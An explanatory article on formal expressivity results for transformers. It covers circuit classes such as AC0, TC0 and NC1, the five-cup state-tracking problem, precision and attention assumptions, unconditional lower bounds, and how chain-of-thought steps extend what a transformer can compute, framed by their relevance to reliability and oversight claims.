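# What formal expressivity results imply about transformer reliability and oversight

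## What transformers and expressivity theorems are

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Vaswani and colleagues published the design in 2017, and nearly every large language model now uses it. An expressivity theorem is a proven statement about which functions a transformer can compute with some setting of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), whether or not training finds that setting. Some of these theorems are limit results, which show that no setting of the weights lets a given kind of transformer compute a certain function at all input lengths. Others are construction results, which show that such a setting exists.

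People cite the theorems to support safety claims, such as that AI agents can never be reliable, or that a model must write its hard reasoning down where an overseer can read it. Reliability here means how often a deployed model does its task correctly on the inputs it actually receives. Oversight means the ability of people, or of other models working for them, to find out what a model is doing, check its work and correct it. The theorems are about strings, circuits and rates of growth, so much of the work in judging a safety claim is figuring out what they imply about reliability and oversight.

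### From tokens to an answer

Text reaches the network as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by adding a vector that depends on the token to one that depends on its position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in *n* vectors, one per token, and outputs *n* new ones.

Inside a layer, attention moves information between positions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives the standard definition. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, it scores every position *j* by taking the dot product of *i*'s query with *j*'s key and dividing by the square root of the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add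 up to 1 by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Position *i* then receives the weighted average of the values. In a language model, a mask limits this average to position *i* and the positions before it. After attention, a small feed-forward network changes the vector at each position separately.

A forward pass is one run of the network through all its layers. The vector at the last position then yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks the most likely token or draws one at random, appends it to the input and runs the network again. A language model generates all its text this way, one token per pass. The intermediate tokens it writes and reads back before answering are its chain of thought, and they greatly extend what it can compute.

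The design feature that matters most for the theorems is that engineers fix the number of layers when they build the network. An input ten times longer has ten times as many vectors, but the network updates them in parallel and uses the same number of layers. So within a single forward pass, the number of steps that have to happen one after another stays the same however long the input is.

### Five cups

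Theorists mostly study the transformer as a recogniser, a device that reads a string and answers yes or no. The final vector yields a single number between 0 and 1 instead of next-token probabilities, and the transformer accepts the string if that number is at least ½. The set of strings it accepts is called its "language". This setup loses little generality, since a question with a longer answer can be split into several yes/no questions.

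A running example will help. Five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Someone swaps them *n* times, and the question is where each cup ends up. Here are four swaps worked by hand:

| Move | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | E |
| Swap places 1 and 2 | B | A | C | D | E |
| Swap places 2 and 3 | B | C | A | D | E |
| Swap places 3 and 5 | B | C | E | D | A |
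| Swap places 1 and 4 | D | C | E | B | A |

The order of the swaps matters, so counting how often each one occurs isn't enough to determine the answer. If the first two swaps in the table were done in the opposite order, cup A would be at place 2 after them instead of place 3.

Mathematicians call this the word problem for S₅, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. The full problem allows any rearrangement as a single move, which makes little difference because any rearrangement of five cups takes at most four swaps. The yes/no question varies slightly between papers. *Lost in Tokenization* (2026), on feeding graphs to transformers, uses the question of whether a given item ends at a given place (does A end at place 5? yes). *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) uses the question of whether every item ends where it started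 (here, no).

A person with a pencil can do this easily by writing down a row of five letters and updating it after each move. A machine with 120 internal states can do the same for a sequence of any length. But this method takes *n* steps in series for *n* moves, and a transformer's forward pass has a fixed number of layers.

The puzzle stands in for less artificial tasks. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) gives the example of reading a long log of moves and working out which item is now in which slot. A language model usually reads any single event correctly, but the task is difficult because the final state depends on all of them. According to *M²RNN* (2026), a paper that proposes a rival architecture, following chess moves or evaluating programs is at least as hard as the S₅ problem.

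Expressivity theorems consider strings of any length, even though every real model has a maximum input, because a maximum would leave only finitely many strings. A big enough lookup table could then handle all of them, and the differences between kinds of problem would vanish. Strobl and colleagues anticipate the complaint that this is too abstract. They reply that the maximum keeps growing, and that some of the failures the theory leads one to expect appear at short lengths. In one set of experiments, transformers failed to learn whether a string contains an odd number of 1s at lengths between 2 and 50. This is a fair defence of the subject, but a limit result alone doesn't give the length at which failures start.

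### Circuits and the classes built from them

To compare transformers with other machines, theorists use Boolean circuits. A circuit takes in bits and passes them through gates: NOT flips a bit, AND gives 1 if all its inputs are 1, OR gives 1 if any input is. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the longest path from an input to the output, so depth measures how many steps must happen in sequence and size measures total work. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, which means that a problem needs a whole family of circuits, one for each input length, together with a simple rule for generating them. (Without the rule, one could hide the answers in the choice of circuit.)

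Four classes of problem recur in the literature. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

| Class | What it allows | A problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Fixed depth, polynomial size, AND and OR gates with any number of inputs | Does the string contain a 1? |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which give 1 when most of their inputs are 1 | Sorting; multiplying integers |
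| NC1 | Polynomial size, at most two inputs per gate, depth that grows with the logarithm of *n* | The five cups |
| P | An ordinary algorithm with a polynomial number of steps | Computing the output of any given circuit |

Like a TC0 circuit, a transformer's forward pass has a fixed depth and a number of parallel parts that grows with the input. The averaging in attention is the operation that requires majority gates. The theorems that limit a forward pass to TC0 build on this resemblance.

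Tracking the cups is in NC1 because neighbouring moves can be combined in pairs, which is quicker than the pencil method. In the table above, the first two swaps together send whatever is at place 1 to place 3, place 2 to place 1, and place 3 to place 2. The last two together exchange places 3 and 5 and places 1 and 4. Combining these two results takes cup A from place 1 to 3 to 5, cup B from 2 to 1 to 4, and so on, which agrees with the table. Each combination is a lookup in a table whose size does not depend on *n*. Each round halves the number of moves, so a thousand moves take about ten rounds and a million take about twenty.

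Twenty rounds is very few, but the number still grows as the input gets longer. To show that the cup problem is in TC0, someone would have to find a method whose number of rounds stays fixed however long the input is.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

Each class in the table contains the one above it. TC0 is known to be strictly larger than AC0, because fixed-depth circuits of polynomial size cannot compute majority without majority gates. Nobody has proved that any class below TC0 in the table is strictly larger than the one directly above it. TC0 might equal NC1, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is open whether TC0 equals P. Nearly all specialists believe the classes differ.

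In the 1980s David Barrington proved that the five-cup problem is complete for NC1, meaning that a simple AC0 circuit can rewrite any NC1 problem as a cup problem. If TC0 circuits, which have fixed depth and majority gates, could track the cups, they could solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 would equal NC1. Five is the smallest number of cups for which Barrington's result holds. With four or fewer, the group of rearrangements is "solvable", which roughly means that it can be built up from counting in cycles, and TC0 circuits can track the cups.

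The statement "no transformer can follow five cups in a single forward pass at every length" rests on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* states this assumption. The background section of *M²RNN* omits it and places such tasks strictly outside what transformers can express. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) frames the open question as whether TC0 contains all regular languages, which are the languages that some machine with finitely many states can recognise.

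Strobl and colleagues list one problem that is known unconditionally to lie outside TC0, the permanent of a matrix. To compute it, you multiply the entries for each way of picking one entry from every row and column, then add up the products. But there is no known polynomial-time algorithm for the permanent, so it is not a useful example of an easy task that transformers fail.

Widely held conjectures in complexity theory had a mixed record in 2026. In the blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that colleagues had for decades expressed "extreme confidence" that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2, meaning that multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes barely more than *n*² operations. An AI-generated proof in November showed that the exponent is 9/4. OpenAI and Anthropic also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how slow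 any algorithm for certain logic puzzles must be, on which a good deal of theory had rested. Proofs in the same month that VP and VNP differ, an algebraic analogue of the claim that P and NP differ, confirmed what experts had expected. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports being 96% confident after these results that P and NP differ, down from 97% before.

The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Lance Fortnow's catalogue of the results that OpenAI released in October, lists 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science, and no title among them separates TC0 from NC1 or from P. P versus NP was still open on 3 December, when Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that readers should not expect an AI solution soon, though Aaronson does expect one before long. Even a proof that P and NP differ would leave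 the transformer results conditional, because it would not separate classes within P, such as TC0 and NC1. Open problems are being solved so quickly that anyone who relies on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ should check whether it has been settled.

### Attention and precision

The "transformer" in a theorem is always an idealised one, and small choices in the idealisation can move it from one class to another.

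How to model attention is one such choice. Softmax gives every position some weight, which complicates proofs. Many papers replace it with hard attention, which gives weight only to positions with the highest score. If the scores are 2, 2 and 0, unique hard attention gives all the weight to one of the 2s, while average hard attention gives each of them ½. With unique hard attention, a transformer recognises only languages in AC0. With average hard attention or softmax, it can recognise some languages outside AC0, but none outside TC0 under the usual assumptions about precision. Deployed models use softmax, so theorems about average hard attention don't describe them exactly. These theorems are still relevant, as Strobl and colleagues mention an argument that average hard attention realistically approximates how trained transformers behave.

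The other is precision. Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32. If the smallest fraction a machine can store is 1/1,000 and attention spreads evenly over 10,000 tokens, each weight should be 1/10,000, but the machine rounds it to zero. A transformer with fixed precision therefore cannot average over a long enough input, and it can compute only what AC0 circuits can. Assuming unlimited precision makes the model too powerful, because a single number could then hold an entire book.

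The common compromise is log precision, where the bit length of the numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length. This gives about ten bits for a thousand tokens and twenty for a million, enough to identify any position in the input. David Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that the TC⁰ limit also holds at levels of precision far beyond anything practical.

It also matters when a transformer rounds its numbers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that real machines round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Earlier proofs had assumed a single rounding at the end. Their model also allows a different transformer for each input length, whereas most other papers require one set of weights that works for all lengths.

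### Existence, training and error

A theorem that a transformer can perform some task establishes that suitable weights exist. It doesn't establish whether training on realistic data finds those weights (learnability), or how often the trained model errs on the inputs it gets. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

This mistake is easy to make with limit results because they sound absolute. One wrong answer on one string is enough to show that a transformer does not compute a function at all lengths. The theorem would still hold for a model that erred on only one in a million of the cup sequences it was given. When Li and colleagues trained transformers on the five-cup problem and had them answer without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing one of five places. The theorem is as consistent with 99% accuracy as with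 20%, so it doesn't predict that result.

Construction results mislead in the opposite way. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, a set of tasks in which a program updates its variables many times and the model has to give their final values. The tasks come in four grades. In the easiest, variables keep their starting values. The next three involve overwriting a variable with a new value, then adding to a variable's own value, and finally swapping two variables, which is another form of the cup problem. Weights that solve the easiest grade provably exist, even with softmax attention and fixed precision.

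The researchers trained transformers of 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000. On the easiest grade, the models did well at the training lengths but failed on longer sequences, either immediately or at roughly ten times the training length, depending on how the network encoded position. Weights that solve the task exist, but training found different ones, which most likely implement a shortcut that works at familiar lengths.

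Proofs can also cover training. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer leads transformers to reason if the data are right. Such results require assumptions about the data as well as the network.

StateBench also gives error rates for commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They did well on the two easier grades. On adding and swapping, their accuracy fell with length and reached chance level between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The limit result may not explain the failure on swapping, because the models also failed at adding to a variable, a task for which log-precision transformers with average hard attention provably have suitable weights at every length.

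## What a transformer can compute in one pass

### Parity and nested brackets

The earliest results on the limits of transformers concern two simple tasks. Parity requires deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. The bracket task requires deciding whether round and square brackets close in the right order, as they do in ([]) but not in ([)]. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that transformers with unique hard attention cannot do either task for inputs of every length. In such a transformer, each attention head (one of several copies of the attention mechanism that run side by side in a layer) copies from the single position with the highest score. The proof allows unlimited precision and any feed-forward network, but requires the numbers of layers and heads to stay fixed as the input grows.

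Hahn sets a small share of the input symbols to high-scoring values, which forces every head in the first layer to attend to those symbols or to a handful of others, whatever the rest of the string contains. Setting a few more symbols does the same for the second layer, and so on for each later layer. The output then depends on at most *c* of the symbols that are still free to vary, where *c* does not grow with the length of the string. In a long enough string, there is therefore a free bit that can be flipped to change the parity without changing the network's answer.

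This argument doesn't apply to tasks where a single symbol can determine the answer. To check that a string contains no 0s, for instance, a head only has to attend to a 0 if there is one.

Hahn proved a weaker result for softmax attention, which deployed models use. If the functions inside the network are smooth, changing one of *n* input symbols changes the final vector by an amount that shrinks like 1/*n*. Strings with even and odd parity then produce almost the same vector, and the model's predictions of the next symbol drift towards chance. But a recogniser's output only has to be on the correct side of ½, by any margin. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, note that two-layer softmax transformers can solve both parity and brackets. The claim that transformers cannot compute parity is therefore false for softmax attention, although training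 may still fail to find the weights.

Brackets are also easier to process if they don't nest too deeply. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) shows that *D* + 1 layers of hard attention can process brackets nested at most *D* deep. Eleven layers are therefore enough for ten levels of nesting, which is more than most sentences contain.

### Hard attention and AC0

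*Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) proved that everything a transformer with unique hard attention can recognise lies within AC0, the class of fixed-depth circuits with AND and OR gates. Hahn's results follow, because parity and bracket matching lie outside AC0.

Under unique hard attention, the vector at a position depends only on which symbols and positions it has copied from, directly or through earlier layers, so a circuit can carry a record of those instead of the vector. For a binary string of 1,000 symbols, the record starts at 22 bits: two for the symbol (0, 1 or an end marker), ten for its position and ten for the length of the string. With one head per layer, each layer doubles the record, because the position adds the record it copied to its own. The record is therefore 44 bits after one layer and 88 after two. For a million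 symbols, it starts at 42 bits and grows to 84 and then 168. With a fixed number of layers, the size of the record grows only with the logarithm of the string's length.

Records this short are useful because a fixed-depth circuit can look up any function of them. A record of *c* log₂ *n* bits has *n*ᶜ possible values. The circuit has one AND gate for each value and one OR gate for each output bit, which combines the AND gates for the values where that bit is 1. Counting the NOT gates at the bottom, the circuit has depth three and polynomial size.

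To find the position with the highest score, the circuit compares all pairs of scores at once. One AND gate per position then checks whether that position's score was higher in all its comparisons. None of this involves counting, so the circuit needs no majority gates.

The argument fails when heads can average, because an average over an arbitrary set of positions can take exponentially many values. Averaging 0s and 1s over the whole string and comparing the result with ½ computes majority, which AC0 circuits cannot do. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) shows that TC0 circuits, which add majority gates to AC0, can simulate hard attention with averaging when the numbers are floating-point.

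### Softmax attention and TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, extended the TC0 limit to softmax attention. They assume that the number of layers is fixed and that the vector at each position fits into *c* log *n* bits, for some constant *c*. Their proof turns the network into a circuit piece by piece:

1. The starting vector at each position depends only on the token and its position. Both are short, so the lookup circuit described above computes the vector at depth 3.
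2. For every pair of positions *i* and *j*, the exponentiated attention score depends on two short vectors. Another lookup of depth 3 computes it, for all *n*² pairs at once.
3. For each *i*, the circuit adds up the *n* scores to get the denominator of the softmax. This step needs majority gates. Its depth is some fixed number *a*.
4. The circuit divides each score by the total and multiplies the result by the vector at *j*. All the inputs are short, so this is a lookup of depth 3.
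5. It adds the *n* weighted vectors, again at depth *a*.
6. It combines the outputs of the heads and applies the feed-forward network, in a last lookup of depth 3.

Steps 2 to 6 make up one layer and have depth 9 + 2*a*, so a network with *d* layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2*a*)*d*. For 100 layers, the depth is 903 + 200*a*, whether the input has a thousand tokens or a billion. Each layer adds a polynomial number of gates, so the total number of gates is also polynomial.

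Adding *n* numbers requires majority gates because, when every number is 0 or 1, the sum shows whether more than half of them are 1. With these gates, a circuit can count the 1s by checking in parallel whether there is at least one, at least two, and so on. Circuits for adding longer numbers build on this method.

The lookups make the proof very general, since they work for any scoring function and any feed-forward network, but they also make the circuit enormous. A vector of 10,000 numbers with 16 bits each has 160,000 bits. For an input of a million tokens, log *n* is about 20, so *c* = 8,000 and the lookup table has *n*⁸⁰⁰⁰ rows, which still counts as polynomial. The theorem constrains how many steps happen in series and should not be read as a limit on the total work a real network does.

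The TC0 limit depends little on the assumption about precision. Chiang (2024) proved that softmax transformers stay within TC0 even if the number of bits in their numbers grows as any fixed power of *n*. For average hard attention, he needs no rounding if the weights are fractions and the network has no layer normalisation (a step that rescales each vector). The hard part is adding *n* floating-point numbers of very different sizes. Chiang's circuit groups numbers of similar size into blocks and adds each block exactly. The largest block determines the result, except that the sign of the second largest sometimes decides which way to round.

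Lowering the precision to a fixed number of bits does change the class, to AC0. One reason is that small attention weights round to zero. Another is that in any fixed floating-point format, a running sum of 1s eventually stops growing, a fact used in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026). With three significant bits, for example, 8 + 1 rounds back to 8, so eight 1s and a thousand 1s have the same sum. The transformers studied in that paper, which have no information about position, can check that a string contains exactly five *a*s but not that it contains more *a*s than *b*s. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the sum stops growing only at about 16.8 million, so for shorter prompts, log precision may describe real counting better than fixed precision does, even though real hardware has fixed precision.

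All the limits in this table are for a single forward pass through a fixed number of layers:

| Attention | Precision | Everything it recognises lies in |
|---|---|---|
| Unique hard | Unlimited | AC0 |
| Average hard | Unlimited, under Chiang's conditions | TC0 |
| Softmax or average hard | Fixed number of bits | AC0 |
| Softmax | Proportional to log *n* | TC0 |
| Softmax | Any fixed power of *n* | TC0 |

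Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the limit comes from the same parallelism that lets engineers train transformers at enormous scale. A transformer processes all positions at once, and any equally parallel architecture should run into similar limits. They call this idea speculative. They also suggest, without evidence, that the limit might help learning by ruling out many useless functions.

### Why the cups fall outside

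If TC0 and NC1 differ, no log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cups in one pass at every length. The construction above would turn such a transformer into a family of TC0 circuits for the cup problem, and by Barrington's theorem TC0 would then equal NC1. If the two classes turned out to be equal, the TC0 theorem would give no reason to think that a transformer can't follow the cups.

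Chiang points out that every regular language is either complete for NC1 or belongs to ACC0, a class inside TC0 whose circuits can count modulo a fixed number. With suitable position encodings, transformers with average hard attention can recognise all the regular languages in ACC0, but none of the NC1-complete ones unless TC0 equals NC1. Parity and the four-cup puzzle are in ACC0, while the five-cup puzzle is NC1-complete.

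Logical formulas give a more familiar example. A transformer can check that the brackets match in a formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1). Working out whether such a formula is true (this one is) is complete for NC1, so if the same conjecture holds, a transformer cannot do this for long formulas in one pass. Hahn noted that proving this for softmax attention without relying on a conjecture would settle a long-open question about circuits, so such a proof is unlikely soon.

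Other impossibility results rest on a safer assumption than the five-cups example does. Merrill and Sabharwal give the examples of solving systems of linear equations and deciding whether a given grammar generates a given string. Both problems are complete for P, so a transformer can't solve them in one pass if TC0 differs from P. Because P contains NC1, this assumption is weaker than the assumption that TC0 differs from NC1, and so less likely to be false.

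Merrill and Sabharwal say that a transformer may solve these problems easily when *n* is small, and that their setup doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output.

### Limits that need no conjecture

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves outright that a single attention layer cannot reliably compose two functions when their domains are large enough. The proof works by counting how much information attention can carry. For example, a prompt might list the mother of each of *n* people, then the profession of each possible mother, and end with the question "what is the profession of John's mother?" Answering requires composing mother-of and profession-of, so a single layer cannot do it reliably once *n* is large enough.

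In the proof, three people each hold part of the prompt. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions and Xavier has the question. Softmax attention computes a fraction whose numerator and denominator are sums over tokens, so Faye can add up the terms for her own tokens and send Xavier just the totals. If each head's output has dimension *d*, she sends *d* numbers per head for the numerator and one for the denominator. With *H* heads and *p* bits per number, Faye sends *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits.

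Now suppose Grace tells Xavier that John's mother is Helen, and her message doesn't count toward the communication limit. Xavier still has to get Helen's profession from Faye's message, which Faye wrote without knowing that the question would depend on Helen. Her message must therefore encode everyone's profession. With *n* people and *n* professions, there are *n*ⁿ possible lists, and it takes *n* log *n* bits to tell them apart. If Faye's message is shorter, two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier will answer some question incorrectly for one of them.

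The layer fails whenever *H*(*d* + 1)*p* is less than *n* log *n*. If the shortfall is *R* bits, the layer answers wrongly with probability at least *R*/(3*n* log *n*), averaged over random lists and questions.

A layer with 128 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can carry 128 × 129 × 16 = 264,192 bits. With 32,768 people, the list of professions takes 32,768 × 15 = 491,520 bits. The layer falls 227,328 bits short, so its error rate is at least 227,328 / (3 × 491,520), or about 15%. With 16,384 people, the list takes 229,376 bits, which the layer can carry, so the theorem gives no bound. The lower bound on the error rate never exceeds one third, however long the list gets.

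A second layer removes the obstacle, because the network can find Helen in the first layer and look up her profession in the second. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't hold for multiple layers, though they suspect that deeper networks have a similar weakness. Since deployed models have many layers, the theorem doesn't show that they must fail at questions about John's mother.

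Chen and colleagues proved a version for multi-layer transformers, the first such limit for them that doesn't rely on an unproven conjecture. For a network with *L* layers, the task is a chain of *L* lookups. Each lookup after the first depends on the previous result and on part of the question. The prompt lists the functions in reverse order of use, followed by the question. In a language model, positions cannot attend to anything after them, so the tokens that describe a function get no information about which of its entries will matter.

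The proof treats each function as belonging to a different player and each layer as one round of messages between them. It then identifies inputs that the later players cannot tell apart after one round, then after two, and so on. After *L* rounds, the player who must answer has received the same messages for two inputs with different answers, so it must get one of them wrong.

An *L*-layer decoder with *H* heads, dimension *d* and precision *p* fails at this task whenever *Hdp* is at most *n* raised to the power 1/2⁴ᴸ. With *L* + 1 layers, an exponentially smaller network is enough, because the number of heads can stay fixed and the dimension only has to grow like a power of log *n*.

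The bound, however, applies only to extremely long inputs. In the example above, *Hdp* is 128 × 128 × 16 = 262,144, or 2¹⁸. For one layer the exponent is 1/16, so *n* would have to be at least 2²⁸⁸ tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For two layers it would have to be at least 2⁴⁶⁰⁸. Real networks may well start to fail much earlier, since the proof doesn't aim to find the exact threshold, but the theorem doesn't prove that a particular model fails on a particular prompt.

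One more layer is enough to solve the chain of lookups, but no fixed number of layers is enough for the cups if TC0 and NC1 differ. The unconditional theorems therefore can't replace the conditional ones, though they are still the main source of outright proofs. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) adapts the lookup task to find a function that very shallow quantum circuits can compute but that fixed-depth decoders can compute only if *Hdp* grows as a power of *n*.

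### When depth grows with the input

The TC0 theorem assumes that the number of layers stays the same at every input length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that transformers whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length can recognise every regular language, which includes tracking the cups. They can also solve graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path joins two points in a network. Under the usual conjectures, fixed-depth transformers can do neither.

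Logarithmic depth is enough for the cups because each round combines neighbouring moves in pairs, so doubling the length of the sequence adds only one round. If each round took two layers, for example, 40 layers could handle about a million swaps and 42 layers about two million.

Real models don't get deeper as the prompt gets longer, unless they run some of their layers repeatedly. But a model with a fixed number of layers can use the log-depth method on prompts up to some maximum length, which grows exponentially with the number of layers. The limit result for fixed depth therefore doesn't rule out perfect tracking on every prompt a model receives in practice.

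In StateBench, commercial models fell to chance on a variable-swapping task somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Depth alone probably doesn't explain this failure. Combining swaps in pairs would take sixteen rounds to cover 64,000 swaps, and a network with several dozen layers is deep enough for that unless each round takes many layers. Depth does seem to matter in training, though. In the experiments in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, the depth transformers needed to learn regular languages closely matched the depth the theory requires.

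### What lies inside TC0

Despite its limits, TC0 contains most of arithmetic. Chiang lists operations that TC0 circuits can carry out on numbers whose length is any fixed power of *n*: adding or multiplying two or *n* numbers, dividing, comparing, and finding the largest of *n* numbers.

Multiplication reduces to addition. In binary, long multiplication means writing down a shifted copy of one number for each 1 in the other, then adding the copies. The circuit produces all the copies at once and adds them in a fixed number of steps.

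Sorting reduces to counting. To sort 7, 2, 9 and 4, compare every pair at the same time and count how many numbers are smaller than each one. Two numbers are smaller than 7, so it goes in third place. None is smaller than 2, three are smaller than 9 and one is smaller than 4, so they go in first, fourth and second place. A longer list takes more comparisons but no more steps in series. (If two numbers are equal, the one that came first in the list goes first.)

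The theorems place transformers inside TC0, but they don't show that transformers can solve every problem in it. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a theorem by Li and colleagues that log-precision transformers can compute everything in TC0 if their vectors can grow in length as a power of *n*. With fixed precision and the same growth in vector length, they can compute everything in AC0. Real models have vectors of a fixed length, so both results assume more room than real models have.

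Merrill and Sabharwal instead put the circuit in the prompt. For any depth, they construct a transformer that reads a description of a threshold circuit of that depth and its input bits, then computes the circuit's output in one pass. A transformer can therefore carry out any TC0 computation if the prompt describes a circuit for it.

The size of TC0 also rules out some popular explanations of why models fail. Peng and colleagues discuss experiments in which transformers did badly at multiplying long numbers and solving logic puzzles. They treat multiplication as a case of circuit evaluation, the problem of computing the output of any given circuit. They treat logic puzzles as cases of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true. They prove that transformers cannot solve circuit evaluation, or several restricted forms of satisfiability,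 unless certain complexity classes are equal, and most specialists believe those classes are different. They believe this "goes a long way towards explaining" the failures.

The TC0 limit doesn't explain why a model gets long multiplication wrong in one pass. Evaluating arbitrary circuits is complete for P, but multiplication requires only one particular family of circuits, and shallow threshold circuits can also compute it. The model may lack the width for it, or training may not have found the right weights.

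## What intermediate reasoning steps add

Writing intermediate reasoning steps lets a transformer do more sequential computation without adding layers. Each token it writes comes out of the last layer and goes back into the first, so the next pass can build on a result that took every layer to compute. With *d* layers and *t* written tokens, the longest sequence of computations that can each depend on the previous one grows from about *d* layers to about *d* × *t*.

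Intermediate steps help with a chain of lookups, and the proof does not rely on any conjecture. A network with *L* layers cannot make *L* lookups in one pass if the prompt is long enough. If it writes down the result of each lookup, as in "John's mother is Helen", it only has to make one lookup per pass. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes this as a provable advantage of chain of thought, but adds that the theorem leaves open whether the limit matters on common benchmarks, whose prompts have only a few hundred to a few thousand tokens.

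### Results by number of steps

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, treat the number of written tokens as a resource, like time or memory. They write CoT(*t*(*n*)) for the set of problems that some transformer can solve with at most a constant times *t*(*n*) written tokens on inputs of length *n*. With log precision, the main results are:

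| Written tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About *n* | Every finite-state problem, including the cups, but nothing that takes an ordinary machine much more than *n*² steps |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Everything a computer can solve |

As the second row shows, twenty extra passes on a million-token prompt add little. In *To CoT or To Loop?*, Xu and Sato (2025) give a short argument for why. If the model chooses each token from two symbols, there are 2²⁰ possible chains of twenty tokens, or about a million. A circuit can check all of them at the same time, testing whether the network would have written each token after reading the prompt and the tokens before it. Exactly one chain passes every check, and that chain contains the answer. A vocabulary of 100,000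 tokens raises the number of chains to about *n*¹⁶·⁶, which is still polynomial. Li and colleagues proved that, with fixed precision, a logarithmic number of steps leaves the transformer within AC0. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem for which so few steps would help.

If TC0 and NC1 differ, about *n* intermediate tokens let a transformer do more than it could without them, because they are enough to recognise every regular language. They are probably not enough for every context-free language, the kind that a grammar with nested phrases generates. A chain of length *n* could handle all context-free languages only if some algorithm recognised them in close to *n*² steps. The best methods that Merrill and Sabharwal cite are slower because their running time depends on how fast matrices can be multiplied. With *n*² tokens, a transformer can decide whether a path leads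 from one point to another in a network of one-way links by following links and backtracking at dead ends.

Transformers that write polynomially many intermediate tokens can solve exactly the problems in P. The first half of the proof shows that an ordinary algorithm can simulate the transformer in polynomial time. With *n* input tokens and *t* written ones, each of the *n* + *t* positions attends to at most *n* + *t* positions, so an attention head makes at most (*n* + *t*)² comparisons, each on short numbers. If *t* is polynomial in *n*, so is the total work. The second half, which is harder, shows that a transformer can simulate any polynomial-time algorithm.

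A polynomial number of reasoning steps can still be very large. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, *n*² steps is 100 million. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably intractable in practice.

### Imitating a Turing machine

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, a fixed table of rules takes the current state and the symbol under the head and gives the new state, the symbol to write and the direction the head moves. Any ordinary algorithm can run on a Turing machine with at most a polynomial slowdown.

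A transformer has no tape to overwrite, because tokens stay as they are once written. In the proof by Merrill and Sabharwal, it keeps a log of changes instead. Each token records the new state, the symbol written and the move. Suppose the machine has taken these three steps, starting at cell 0:

| Step | Head at cell | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | X | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | Y | +1 |
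| 3 | 2 | Z | −1 |

To take step 4, the transformer needs the symbol now under the head, which no single token gives directly. It works this out in three stages, which Kolaitis and Sengupta set out plainly:

1. Add up the moves to find the head. Here +1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is at cell 1.
2. Find the most recent step at which the head was at that cell, which is step 2.
3. Read the symbol written at that step, which is Y.

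If the head has never been at the cell, the cell still has its original content, either a symbol from the prompt or a blank. The feed-forward network then applies the rule table, and the transformer writes the token for step 4. Each machine step takes one token, so *t* steps take *t* tokens, plus those needed to write the answer.

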